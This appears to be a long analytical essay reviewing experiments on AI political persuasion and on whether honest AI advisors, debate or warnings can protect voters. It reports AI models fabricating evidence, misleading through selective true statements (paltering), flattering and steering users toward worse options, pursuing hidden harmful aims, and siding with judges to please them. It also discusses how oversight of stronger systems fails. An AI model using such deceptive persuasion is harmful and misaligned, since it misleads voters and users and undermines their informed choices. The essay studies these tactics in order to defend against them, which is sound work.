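But the correcting AI had advantages that a voter's advisor would usually lack. It had the full transcript of the earlier conversation and the persuader's instructions, including the permission to invent evidence. Tarsney's disclosure rules, which would make campaigns publish their prompts, would give an advisor something similar. The persuader also had no chance to reply to the correction. Most importantly, the researchers had already told participants that they had probably heard falsehoods. Participants rated their belief only after both this notice and the conversation with the correcting AI, so we cannot separate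 the rebuttal's effect from the notice's. Some participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

A voter's AI advisor would have to show on its own that the campaign's chatbot had misled her. If she likes the candidate, she may doubt the advisor rather than the chatbot.

### Misleading people with true statements

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whether it was arguing for or against the theory. This improved the accuracy of its claims. An AI fact-checker scored them at about 90 out of 100 on average in both directions. Without the instruction, claims in favour of conspiracy theories had scored about 77 and claims against them about 89.

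With the instruction, the AI misled people about two-thirds less and debunked theories about as effectively as before. Belief rose by about 5 points when it argued for a theory and fell by about 11 points when it argued against one.

Part of the change came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the AI failed to argue for the theory as instructed. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the AI often began by supporting the theory, then turned against it as it brought in accurate facts. These conversations lowered belief by about 14 points. The AI's failure to follow instructions probably reflects the same trained tendency towards honesty that Khan and colleagues noticed in their debaters.

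The instruction also made a difference when the AI did argue for the theory. The researchers compared these conversations with debunking conversations in which the AI would also have been willing to argue for the theory. Debunking had the larger effect, by 3.2 points (p = 0.038). An AI that could not lie was more persuasive when it argued for the truth, which is a truth advantage in the sense used for debate. The advantage is small and comes from a single experiment, and the researchers treat this analysis as exploratory.

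The remaining effect came from paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The AI could no longer fabricate evidence, but it could stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or put true statements side by side to imply something false. Even without the instruction, it had not depended on lies. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims in each of the first three experiments, arguing for a conspiracy theory still raised belief by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points, respectively.

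Besides leaving out the neighbouring cities' rents, the campaign's chatbot could use other true statements to mislead people about the housing plan. It could mention that the rival candidate's largest donor owns 300 flats, without adding that the donor opposed the plan. It could also report that two building firms left the city in the year the plan passed, without adding that both had announced their departure before it passed. A fact-checker that checked each statement separately would approve them all.

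According to Waldron, Rand made the same point about political chatbots, noting that even arguments made from accurate claims can "mislead by omission." High accuracy scores are therefore less reassuring than they seem. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 81% of claims were accurate, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the accurate claims gave a misleading picture.

To deal with paltering, an advisor has to check facts and also work out what the voter is likely to conclude from the whole message, then look for missing information that would change her conclusion. Applying Tarsney's definition of deception requires the same work. In a debate, the opponent would look for the missing information.

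The third experiment contains one hopeful sign for advisors. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be truthful, it dropped many of the false claims it would otherwise have made, so it could evidently tell they were false. An advisor built on a comparable model should then be able to recognise much of what a lying persuader invents. Omissions by a truthful persuader are harder to recognise, because every message leaves out countless facts and only a few of them matter.

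### Models that refuse to mislead

The fourth experiment tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4, all newer models with their developers' normal safeguards. The researchers again allowed the models to invent evidence. The models differed sharply in how far they complied, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory, whereas OpenAI's older GPT-4o had complied readily. Developers can therefore give truth an advantage by training models to refuse, regardless of how well people can resist false arguments themselves.

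The protection would be limited in politics. If one model refuses to help a campaign, the campaign can switch to another, even a small one. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-source model, Llama 3.1-8B, and had it choose whichever of its possible replies seemed most persuasive. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Nobody can withdraw such a model once people have downloaded it.

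Refusal also depends on the model recognising that the conclusion is false. That is fairly easy when someone asks it to argue that astronauts never reached the moon. A campaign would ask for something more ordinary, such as the strongest case against a rival's housing plan. This is a legitimate request, and a model that refused it would be useless to honest campaigns. Yet the model could fulfil it by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A rule against ever leaving out context would be hard for any advocate to follow, since all advocates choose which facts to present.

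### What people were willing to post

The researchers also asked participants in the fourth experiment to write a social media post about their theory, before the conversation and again after it. Participants said how likely they would be to publish each post, and five language models from different developers rated whether it supported or opposed the theory, without knowing which conversation the writer had had. The researchers combined the two measures:

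score = (stance of the post − 50) × likelihood of posting it

The stance runs from 0 (fully against the theory) to 100 (fully in favour), and the likelihood runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a woman writes a post with a stance of 80 and gives a 50% chance that she would publish it. Her score is (80 − 50) × 0.5 = 15. After talking with an AI that argues against the theory, she writes a post with a stance of 30 and puts the chance of publishing it at 60%. Her score is then (30 − 50) × 0.6 = −12, so what she would contribute to public discussion has moved 27 points away from the theory.

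The truth did far better in people's posts than in their private beliefs. Arguing against a conspiracy theory had a large effect on what people posted, while arguing for one had little. People may have been willing to think a theory more likely but not to say so in front of others.

The asymmetry may be smaller than it looks. The main analysis included every conversation, including those in which the AI refused to promote the theory, and GPT-5.2 refused nearly all the time. Refusals would have lowered the average effect of promoting the theory, but they don't show how people respond to a misleading argument they have heard. The posts were also imaginary, so nobody risked embarrassment or gained followers. And reluctance to endorse a conspiracy theory in public may not extend to ordinary political claims. A voter could repeat the figure of 9% to her friends without fear of seeming gullible.

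### Which truth advantage does a defensive advisor need?

In the conspiracy experiments, whether truth had an advantage depends on how one measures it. When GPT-4o was free to lie, arguing for a conspiracy theory shifted average belief about as much as arguing against one. When it was not free to lie, average belief moved further towards the truth than away from it. Large changes of mind were more common among people who had heard the case against a theory than among those who had heard the case for it. People's willingness to post also favoured the truth.

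An honest speaker can cause more large changes in belief than a misleading one without moving people further on average. In an invented example, more extreme than anything experiments have shown, ten voters are each 10 points on the wrong side of a factual question. An honest speaker moves two of them by 40 points and the other eight by 5, an average of 12, and two voters change sides. Another ten voters are each 10 points on the right side, and a misleading speaker moves every one of them by 12. The average is the same, but all ten change sides. This illustrates why large changes may matter a great deal to a person who firmly holds a false belief, but rather little in a close election, where a small change is enough to switch many voters.

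The messages people share mainly affect others. If citizens share corrections more readily than falsehoods, fewer misleading messages reach their friends, and AI advisors have fewer to counter. But each citizen votes according to what she herself believes, and a campaign whose chatbot writes to each voter separately does not need her to forward anything.

A defensive advisor works for one person and has to leave her closer to the truth, so it mostly needs an advantage in average belief. Suppose the voter thinks there is a 50% chance that the housing plan pushed up rents, but would say 40% after studying all the evidence. The campaign's chatbot raises her estimate by 13 points. If her advisor is just as persuasive and the two effects cancel, she returns to 50%. Undoing the chatbot's influence is useful, but she is no closer to 40% than she was at the start.

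The advisor also cancels out the chatbot only if it is as skilled and the voter hears from it as often. A truth advantage would loosen both requirements. If arguing for the truth made a speaker 50% more persuasive, an advisor with two-thirds of the chatbot's general skill could still cancel it out, or the voter could sometimes ignore an equally skilled advisor. Without that advantage, the voter ends up further from the truth whenever the advisor is less skilled than the chatbot or doesn't see one of its messages.

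## What happens when people hear both sides of a public controversy?

A defensive advisor would give voters a second side to listen to. The case for such advisors depends on citizens listening to both sides and on the dispute having a true answer. Both are doubtful in public controversies, because people already have opinions and often disagree about more than the facts.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran the debate experiment closest to politics. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, they asked people with opposing views of the COVID-19 pandemic to judge specific claims about it, with help from either two AI debaters or a single AI advisor.

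### Debating claims about COVID-19

The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that pregnant women with the virus run a higher risk of severe illness.

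People with a correct general view of the pandemic can still misjudge such specific claims. For example, someone who rightly trusts masks may resist the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Before hearing any arguments, mainstream judges were right about 64% of the time and sceptics about 61%.

GPT-4o played both debaters and the lone consultant, who argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Each session had three rounds and took about 11 minutes, and the judge could ask questions. The researchers gave GPT-4o web sources to cite, some reliable and some containing misinformation, and told the consultant that winning mattered more than absolute honesty. Judges saw the citations but could not open the sources. The researchers kept 448 debates and 448 consultancies after discarding incomplete or rushed sessions.

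| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after debates than after consultancies, in which they heard from a lone advisor (p < 0.01). The difference was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points, but consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

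Rahman and colleagues say in their text that the sceptics' 4.7-point difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.2), but they give p < 0.01 in a figure caption. The value in the text is more credible, because chance could easily produce a gap that small between two sets of about 220 sessions.

The 10-point lead probably overstates the benefit of debate. All 68 judges took part in consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Before the debates, these 51 were only about two points more accurate than the full group had been, so they hardly knew more, but they had practised and may have been better at weighing arguments. The rise in their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% is a safer guide because it compares the same people before and after the debates.

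The honest debater may also have had better material. Reliable sources were easy to find, while finding misinformation often required targeted searches of unreliable websites. A well-funded campaign could commission its own misleading reports.

### How often a wrong advisor overturned a correct belief

In 140 of the consultancies, the judge started with the right answer and the advisor argued against it. The judge ended up wrong in 50.7% of them. Mainstream judges gave up a correct answer 60.5% of the time and sceptics 39.1%. In 83 other consultancies, the judge started out wrong and the advisor argued for the truth. The judge switched to the right answer in 74.7% of these.

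The higher second rate does not by itself show a truth advantage, because judges were right more often than wrong to begin with, which left an advisor arguing for a falsehood more people to convert. Across all the consultancies, the share of judges who agreed with the advisor rose from 62% to 84% when the advisor was right and from 39% to 63% when it was wrong. GPT-4o therefore shifted people about equally toward true and false answers, much as it did in the conspiracy experiments when it was free to lie.

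Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning correct answers. Among judges who began with the right answer but less than 40% confidence in it, 40.7% gave it up after a consultancy and 11.8% after a debate. Among those who began at least 70% confident in the right answer, the figures were 26.7% and 13.1%. Debate did not correct significantly more wrong answers than consultancy did, whatever the judge's initial confidence. Judges who began at least 70% confident in a wrong answer corrected it in only a third of debates.

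Hearing both sides also has a drawback, because an opponent weakens honest persuasion as well as dishonest persuasion. The reported figures imply that about 45% of judges who started out wrong were right after a debate, compared with 75% when a lone advisor told them the truth. A voter who cannot tell whether her advisor is honest may still be better off hearing both sides, but a voter whose only source is already honest would be worse off.

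Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancies, where they heard from a lone advisor, which is worse than always claiming 50% confidence. They scored 0.231 after debates, which is only slightly better.

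A campaign may know a lot about the voters it addresses. To test whether such knowledge helps the wrong side, the researchers gave AI judges the backgrounds and beliefs of the human participants. These judges were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters could see the profile and 77.3% when they could not, so tailoring arguments to the judge did not visibly reduce accuracy. However, the AI judges agreed with the people they imitated in only about two-thirds of debates, so they are a weak substitute for real voters.

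The study supports the first premise, that truth has an advantage in debate, among people who already have views on a controversy. The advantage is modest, since judges who were paid to consider a single claim were still wrong three times in ten after 11 minutes.

### When the question has no agreed answer

Experts could look up whether each claim in the COVID-19 study was true. Many political questions have no answer that can be looked up, so it is harder to say what it would mean for a debate to lead people to the truth.

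*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested debate on questions of this kind. Most were moral dilemmas, and some were contested matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers first asked each of four language models every question five times and treated its most frequent answer as its belief. They dropped any question on which rewording changed a model's answer, which left 145 of the original 300.

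The models then debated one another in front of a weaker model, arguing each side in turn. All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own position than when they argued against it. When they argued alone, they were also more persuasive in defending their own position.

The study presents this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The study counts a debater as lying when the debater argues against its own belief, whether or not that belief is true, so the result shows an advantage for sincerity.

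The judge's own leanings may explain much of the sincere side's advantage. When the same question came up repeatedly with different debaters, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time. Language models learn from similar data, so the judge may often have already agreed with the sincere side. The researchers also gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own position and one against it. GPT-5 tended to rate the argument *against* the model's position as clearer and more relevant, so the sincere side seems to have won more debates without making better arguments.

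Even if sincerity did help an AI win over people, it would be a poor standard for a voter's advisor. The four models consistently ranked obeying the law above keeping a promise. A voter might reasonably rank them the other way round, and an advisor that argued best for its own ranking would push her towards its values.

An advisor could also fail in the opposite way, by confirming whatever the voter already thought. When the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's belief and let the model choose a side, it often chose the one that would please the judge.

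Tarsney's standard gives "truth" a more useful meaning here, namely what the voter herself would endorse with full information and enough time. An advisor could then serve the truth on a question of values by helping her reach the view that best fits her own priorities. The 2025 study could not test this because it used no human judges.

### Do competing messages make people more accurate?

Political scientists have studied two-sided persuasion for longer than AI researchers have, often through framing. Framing means presenting an issue so that one consideration seems most important. A campaign can frame a housing plan as relief for tenants or as a burden on homeowners, and both descriptions can be true.

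In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) varied how many frames people read, which side each frame favoured and how strong it was, on issues including a proposal to limit urban growth. A strong frame moved opinion when people read it alone. When people read strong frames from both sides, the effects largely cancelled out, and opinion stayed close to that of people who had read neither. But a strong frame beat a weak one, and repeating a frame added little.

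These experiments give some support to the hope that honest AI advisors could protect people from manipulation, since a single good reply could undo much of the effect of a one-sided message. But Chong and Druckman judged a frame's strength by how persuasive other people had found it. By that measure a misleading frame can be stronger than an accurate one, so competition between frames favours the side with the more appealing argument.

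When opposing arguments cancel out, people also return to their original views, which helps only if those views were sound. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates, judges' accuracy rose by about seven points, so debate did somewhat more than cancel two influences. This may be because the judges were deciding whether a specific claim was true, and the debaters could point to evidence. Framing experiments usually ask people which policy they support, and more evidence may not resolve that.

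On questions of values, having opposing frames cancel out may be closer to what a voter needs. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) found that people who heard opposing frames tended to choose the side that matched their existing principles. Hearing both sides made a single frame less likely to pull them away from those principles. By Tarsney's standard this counts as protection, even though nobody became more accurate.

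Later work suggests that framing has less power in real politics than in many experiments. Amsalem and Zoizner, in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments and found that framing had small effects when people saw competing frames. *Framing Effects*, a web page on this research, describes a study that Bechtel and colleagues (2015) ran during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters who read a frame became more attached to their own party's position, whichever side the frame favoured.

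The Swiss result suggests that an advisor's correction could strengthen the view it was meant to moderate, if voters treat each new argument as another reason to support their own side. The COVID-19 debates showed no such pattern, since mainstream judges and sceptics improved equally. But no party told those judges how to answer, and their decisions would not become law.

### No experiment yet with two opposed AI persuaders

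Researchers could combine the two lines of research by letting voters hear AI persuaders on both sides of a political issue. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Carro and colleagues did present people with opposing AI debaters, but the debates were about developments in science and technology.

The political experiments of 2026 have mostly given each person one AI system to talk to:

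- For *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had a single chatbot argue against each participant's view on the minimum wage or on college tuition for illegal immigrants.
- *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested whether disclosure weakens persuasion. Each of its 1,500 British participants talked with one chatbot that argued for an assigned position.
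- *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compared covert with open persuasion about a universal basic income. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. Neither group heard from an AI on the other side.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) points out that important political choices usually involve rival parties competing to persuade the same people. Its experiments test whether AI persuades better than skilled humans, not what happens when two AI systems compete to persuade the same voter.

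The election experiments of Hause Lin and colleagues used chatbots on both sides, but each voter talked with only one. According to Smithsonian Magazine, people who talked with a chatbot for their own candidate came to support that candidate more strongly. We can't predict the effect of hearing both chatbots by subtracting one chatbot's effect from the other's, because the second chatbot could point out something the first left out, or the voter could believe the one she already agreed with and ignore the other.

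Having already heard the other side does not seem to make people less responsive to arguments for it. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people who recalled hearing many arguments against their conspiracy belief responded to an AI's case against it about as much as everyone else. New arguments, or arguments that answer a person's own reasons, may still move someone who has heard the general dispute many times.

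The closest experiment comes from business research. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants play a city manager who makes a forecast, receives advice and then revises the forecast. The advice comes from a company's AI or a personal AI, and part of the experiment measures how people combine advice from two sources. Their position resembles that of a voter with her own advisor, but the sources offer forecasts and do not try to discredit each other.

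A direct test would randomly assign voters to hear a campaign's chatbot, an honest opponent, both or neither. Researchers would have to measure what voters know as well as how they intend to vote. With voting intentions alone, they could not tell whether the honest opponent had made voters' beliefs more accurate or had only shifted their votes in the other direction.

### One referendum message in three parts

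Suppose the city in the earlier example holds a referendum on extending its housing plan for ten years. A chatbot working for the "no" campaign tells the voter that rents rose 9% under the plan, that an extension would mean a fifth fewer new homes, and that the city should not make homeowners pay for tenants. The message contains a fact, a forecast and a value judgement, and the debate findings apply to each to a different degree.

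The voter's advisor can confirm the rent figure and add that rents in neighbouring cities rose 15%. Debate has worked best in disputes like this one, where an informed opponent can produce evidence that the listener can understand. It is harder to settle whether the plan *caused* rents to rise more slowly than elsewhere, because the evidence fits more than one explanation, as it did in the detective stories.

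Voters can't know before the vote whether the prediction about new homes is true, but a debate can still test its basis. The advisor might find that the campaign's estimate came from a city with much stricter rules, or that it counted projects that builders had already cancelled. These are questions of fact, so the findings on factual disputes apply. But after hearing both sides, the voter must still judge how likely the predicted outcome is, and none of the debate experiments described so far asked judges to make a forecast.

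Honesty can put an advisor at a disadvantage. If the evidence supports a 30% chance of a fall that large, the advisor should give that figure, while the chatbot can say the fall will happen. A single outcome can't show which of them had the probability right. If the fall does happen, the chatbot will look like the better forecaster, even if 30% was the correct estimate. Jones and colleagues found that people learned how reliable an AI assistant was only when they received feedback on the correct answers. Voters would not get that feedback on the housing forecast until years after the referendum.

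The last part of the message is about how to weigh homeowners' interests against tenants'. Two voters could agree on every fact and forecast and still vote differently, because one cares more about affordable rents and the other about the savings people have put into their homes. No judge could be "right" about this in the sense the debate experiments measure. An advisor could still make the choice clearer by estimating how much an average tenant would save and an average homeowner would lose. It could also point out that the phrase "make homeowners pay" implies a loss the campaign has not shown. Both replies address the facts and forecasts behind the value judgement and leave the weighing to the voter.

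A defender of AI advisors can reply that protecting people from factual errors would be very valuable on its own. If AI persuaders rely on factual claims as heavily as they did in the persuasion experiments, an advisor that handles facts well would address their main means of persuasion.

Correcting a fact can also change what a voter expects from a policy and how she votes. Suppose the voter cares mostly about tenants and is inclined to vote "no" only because she thinks the plan pushed up rents. Once she learns from the advisor that rents rose faster elsewhere, she may expect more from an extension and vote for it. Her values would be the same, and the advisor would have protected her ability to act on them.

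The benefit would be smaller for a voter whose choice did not depend on the rent figure. If advisors reliably caught misleading statistics, campaigns could also shift their messages toward predictions and appeals to fairness, where an advisor has less to check.

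## Can an honest advisor hold its own against a stronger or faster persuader?

An advisor can lose an argument even about an easily checked fact if its opponent argues better. Most of the debate experiments had two copies of one model argue with each other, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the sixth premise fails and the advisor is less able than the persuader.

### How much skill can a truth advantage replace?

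The Elo formula, which turns a gap in ratings into a chance of winning, gives a rough idea. Suppose that every debater's rating is 200 points higher when it defends the correct answer than when it defends the incorrect one. The honest debater's chances then fall as it becomes less skilled than its opponent:

| Honest debater's general skill | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|
| Equal to its opponent's | 76% |
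| 100 points lower | 64% |
| 200 points lower | 50% |
| 400 points lower | 24% |
| 600 points lower | 9% |

These figures illustrate the formula and are not experimental results. A skill gap of 200 points cancels the truth advantage, and with any larger gap the judge would be wrong more often than right. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, GPT-4-Turbo rated about 200 points above GPT-3.5-Turbo when both chose among 16 drafts. On these assumptions, if the honest advisor were one generation behind the campaign's chatbot, the judge would be right only about half the time.

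The illustration assumes that the truth advantage is the same at every level of skill. If it grows with skill, as it did in the tournament, a weak advisor does slightly better. Suppose the advisor has a rating of 100 when it defends the truth, and the persuader is 200 points more skilled on average. If the persuader's ratings are 350 for correct answers and 50 for incorrect ones, the advisor beats its false claims 57% of the time. If the persuader is especially good at deception, with ratings of 250 and 150, the advisor wins only 43% of the time. The advisor's chances depend on how well the persuader defends falsehoods, which its overall rating doesn't show.

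The tournament supports using the formula for small mismatches, because no debater played against itself and the researchers chose the ratings that best reproduced the results of these unequal matches. But it provides little direct evidence about a gap as large as 400 points, because the Swiss format paired debaters who were close together in the ranking and each of the 20 debaters played only four matches.

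Transcripts of the debates that human judges got wrong suggest what mistakes a weaker advisor would make. The honest debater's main failing was its choice of quotations, and in 26% of these debates it failed to answer its opponent's arguments adequately. A better model might avoid both mistakes. In 26% of the debates, including some of the same ones, quotations could not easily show that the correct answer was right, and a more skilled debater would help less with that problem.

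In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied larger gaps between the two sides. They had models of different abilities play four games in which one side supervises or tries to catch the other, and estimated how the supervisor's success falls as the gap widens. For a system 400 Elo points stronger than its supervisor in general ability, they estimated that supervision would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% in the other three games. A voter could hardly rely on an advisor that failed nearly half the time. Their scale measures general ability rather than skill at debating, so their 400 points are not equivalent to the 400 points in the table.

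### AI against skilled human persuaders

Debate rules also usually give both sides the same number of words, whereas a campaign's chatbot has no word limit. Khan and colleagues kept lengths equal because, when they let debaters write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, those that wrote more earned higher ratings from the model judge, which seemed to favour length over quality.

The best evidence on the value of length and speed comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Three of them measured opinion change much as the earlier British experiments did, but participants discussed one of ten policy proposals by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these participants with people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political subject. They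 instructed the AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by giving information.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to debating champions:

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on attitudes, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
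| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with an AI coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, in the first two experiments none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among participants who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

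Coaching did little to close the gap. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance.

AI also raised more money than human canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a non-political chat, talking with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

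Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also found no lasting effect on donations. But a campaign that messages voters in the last week before an election needs its effect to last only a few days.

### Why the AI models won

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words. The AI models produced 294 words almost instantly. To measure the effect of this difference, the researchers limited AI models to about 55 words per reply and made them wait about 92 seconds before each one. The limits reduced the models' effect by 4.2 points and left them level with the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The researchers changed speed and length together, so the result does not show which mattered more.

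The limits also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. Participants' ratings fit the explanation that making more claims is more persuasive. The limits lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. But the researchers did not vary the number of claims separately, so some other feature of long, fast replies may have contributed.

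As in the earlier British experiments, false claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). A persuader therefore loses little by adding false claims to its case, unless someone else points them out.

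### What can an accurate and brief advisor do?

A voter's advisor is also an AI, so it can write as fast as the campaign's chatbot. It is limited by how many true, relevant claims it can find and how much the voter is willing to read. The AI persuaders made about six checkable claims per message. An advisor that kept its replies to 55 words could answer perhaps two of them. If it spent 25 words on each of the 37 claims in a conversation, the voter would have to read more than 900 words of corrections on top of nearly 2,000 words from the chatbot.

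An advisor that argued the opposite case at human length would probably be less persuasive than a campaign's AI with no such limit. The AI models moved people by about 14 points without limits and about 10 when held to human length. If opposing effects simply subtracted, the voter would end up about four points closer to the campaign's position.

But an advisor can respond to what the chatbot has written, so it may do better than this subtraction suggests. Suppose the chatbot says that rents rose 9%, quotes three struggling tenants, and calculates what the increase costs a family each year. All three points suggest that the housing plan is to blame, but they become much less convincing once the voter learns that rents rose 15% in neighbouring cities. An advisor that keeps its answers short therefore has to find the claims that the voter's conclusion depends on, which takes the same kind of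 judgement as choosing good quotations in a debate.

A messaging platform could limit how much campaign chatbots write and how quickly they reply, rather than leaving an advisor to match their volume. The experiments suggest that these limits would make the chatbots about as persuasive as a coached debating champion, which is still very persuasive. An advisor could also condense a long message to its main claims before the voter reads it, though this would give the advisor a great deal of power over what she sees. The experiments did not test either measure together with an advisor.

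Equal access to the best models would not remove every imbalance. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* warns that the companies supplying these models could favor one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for. If a campaign's chatbot and a voter's advisor both run on the same company's model, that company's rules could make one side's case stronger.

### Warnings during a conversation

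An advisor may not have to win an argument if a warning is enough to make the voter more careful. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 Americans, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and to research a work presentation. At ten points the chatbot tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or by describing one option more warmly than another. In one case it favoured a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative.

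A separate model checked each exchange for possible manipulation. When it flagged one, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, named the type of manipulation and invited the participant to reconsider. The dog did not argue with the chatbot or recommend a choice. Participants who received no warnings followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations, compared with 53.7% for those who received warnings they could dismiss. The share who chose the worse hotel was 50% without warnings and 13% with these warnings.

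Other versions of the warning had less clear effects. Participants who had to write a reply before continuing followed 63.0% of the recommendations, which was not significantly different from having no warnings. Briefing people beforehand lowered the figure to about 60%, but this was not a significant difference either. Each version had only 30 participants, so the experiment can't establish which one works best.

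Across the experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and those who saw warnings did not report significantly more manipulation afterwards than those who saw none. The dismissable warnings therefore seem to have changed people's choices without making them better at recognising manipulation. Once such an advisor was switched off, a voter who had used it might be as easy to manipulate as one who never had it.

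The detector also raised about four false alarms per person over 28 messages. The main measure counted only choices that the chatbot had tried to steer, so it does not show whether the warnings also put people off sound suggestions. In politics, an advisor that made voters suspicious of every campaign message would weaken honest campaigns as well as deceptive ones.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, found a larger effect with more detailed warnings. They had 488 Americans ask an AI for everyday advice, such as how to manage their money. The AI had a hidden, harmful aim, such as leading them towards high-risk financial decisions. About half used an interface called DISARM. After the AI's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the AI could be manipulative. From then on it labelled manipulative replies, and participants could open an explanation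 that highlighted the manipulative wording, named the tactic and described the aim it might serve.

Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's aim on a 100-point scale without the warnings, and 3.3 points with them. The warnings also lowered participants' trust in the AI's intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Participants confronted the AI about its motives in under 5% of their messages and disputed the content of its advice in 28%. DISARM supplied no counterarguments, so participants had to come up with these objections themselves.

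However, DISARM did not have to detect the manipulation. The researchers had the AI choose its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and the interface took its labels from that plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them little more than chance would predict. The experiment therefore suggests how much an advisor could achieve if campaigns had to reveal their chatbots' instructions, as Tarsney proposes, but it is weaker evidence that an advisor could detect manipulation on its own.

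The detector in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment had an easier task, because the researchers scripted five recognisable kinds of manipulation. Neither system was built for a message like the one about rents, which contains a correct figure and no flattery, and doesn't hide which side sent it. Spotting what it leaves out takes knowledge of the subject as well as of manipulative tactics.

Simpler labels seem to help less. In a shopping experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues review, marking promoted products as "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect of steering shoppers towards them. In another, people who recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the promoted option. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive.

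### Showing the other side

Some defences can supply the information that a persuader leaves out. Chandler's *TruthBot* describes a prototype in which a second model answers the same question as the persuader, with instructions to give the strongest evidence on every side and to say where experts agree. The user sees the two answers together. The second model does not rebut the persuader's answer directly.

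Chandler tested the prototype on 15 propositions, six of them about public policy, in 18,000 conversations. AI models played the users, so the results are only a rough guide to how people would respond. Without TruthBot, manipulative answers moved the simulated users 19 to 27 points away from the position Chandler judged the evidence to support. Adding TruthBot reduced this shift by 30% to 71% in five of the six combinations of models tested. In the sixth, the users ended up closer to that position than they had started. When the other model was giving balanced answers, TruthBot did not make it noticeably less helpful.

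With the same persuader and simulated user, a TruthBot built on the persuader's own model reduced manipulation by 71%, while one built on a much larger model reduced it by 60% to 63%. Greater size did not help in this comparison. However, TruthBot never ran on a smaller model than the persuader did, and voters are more likely to face that situation.

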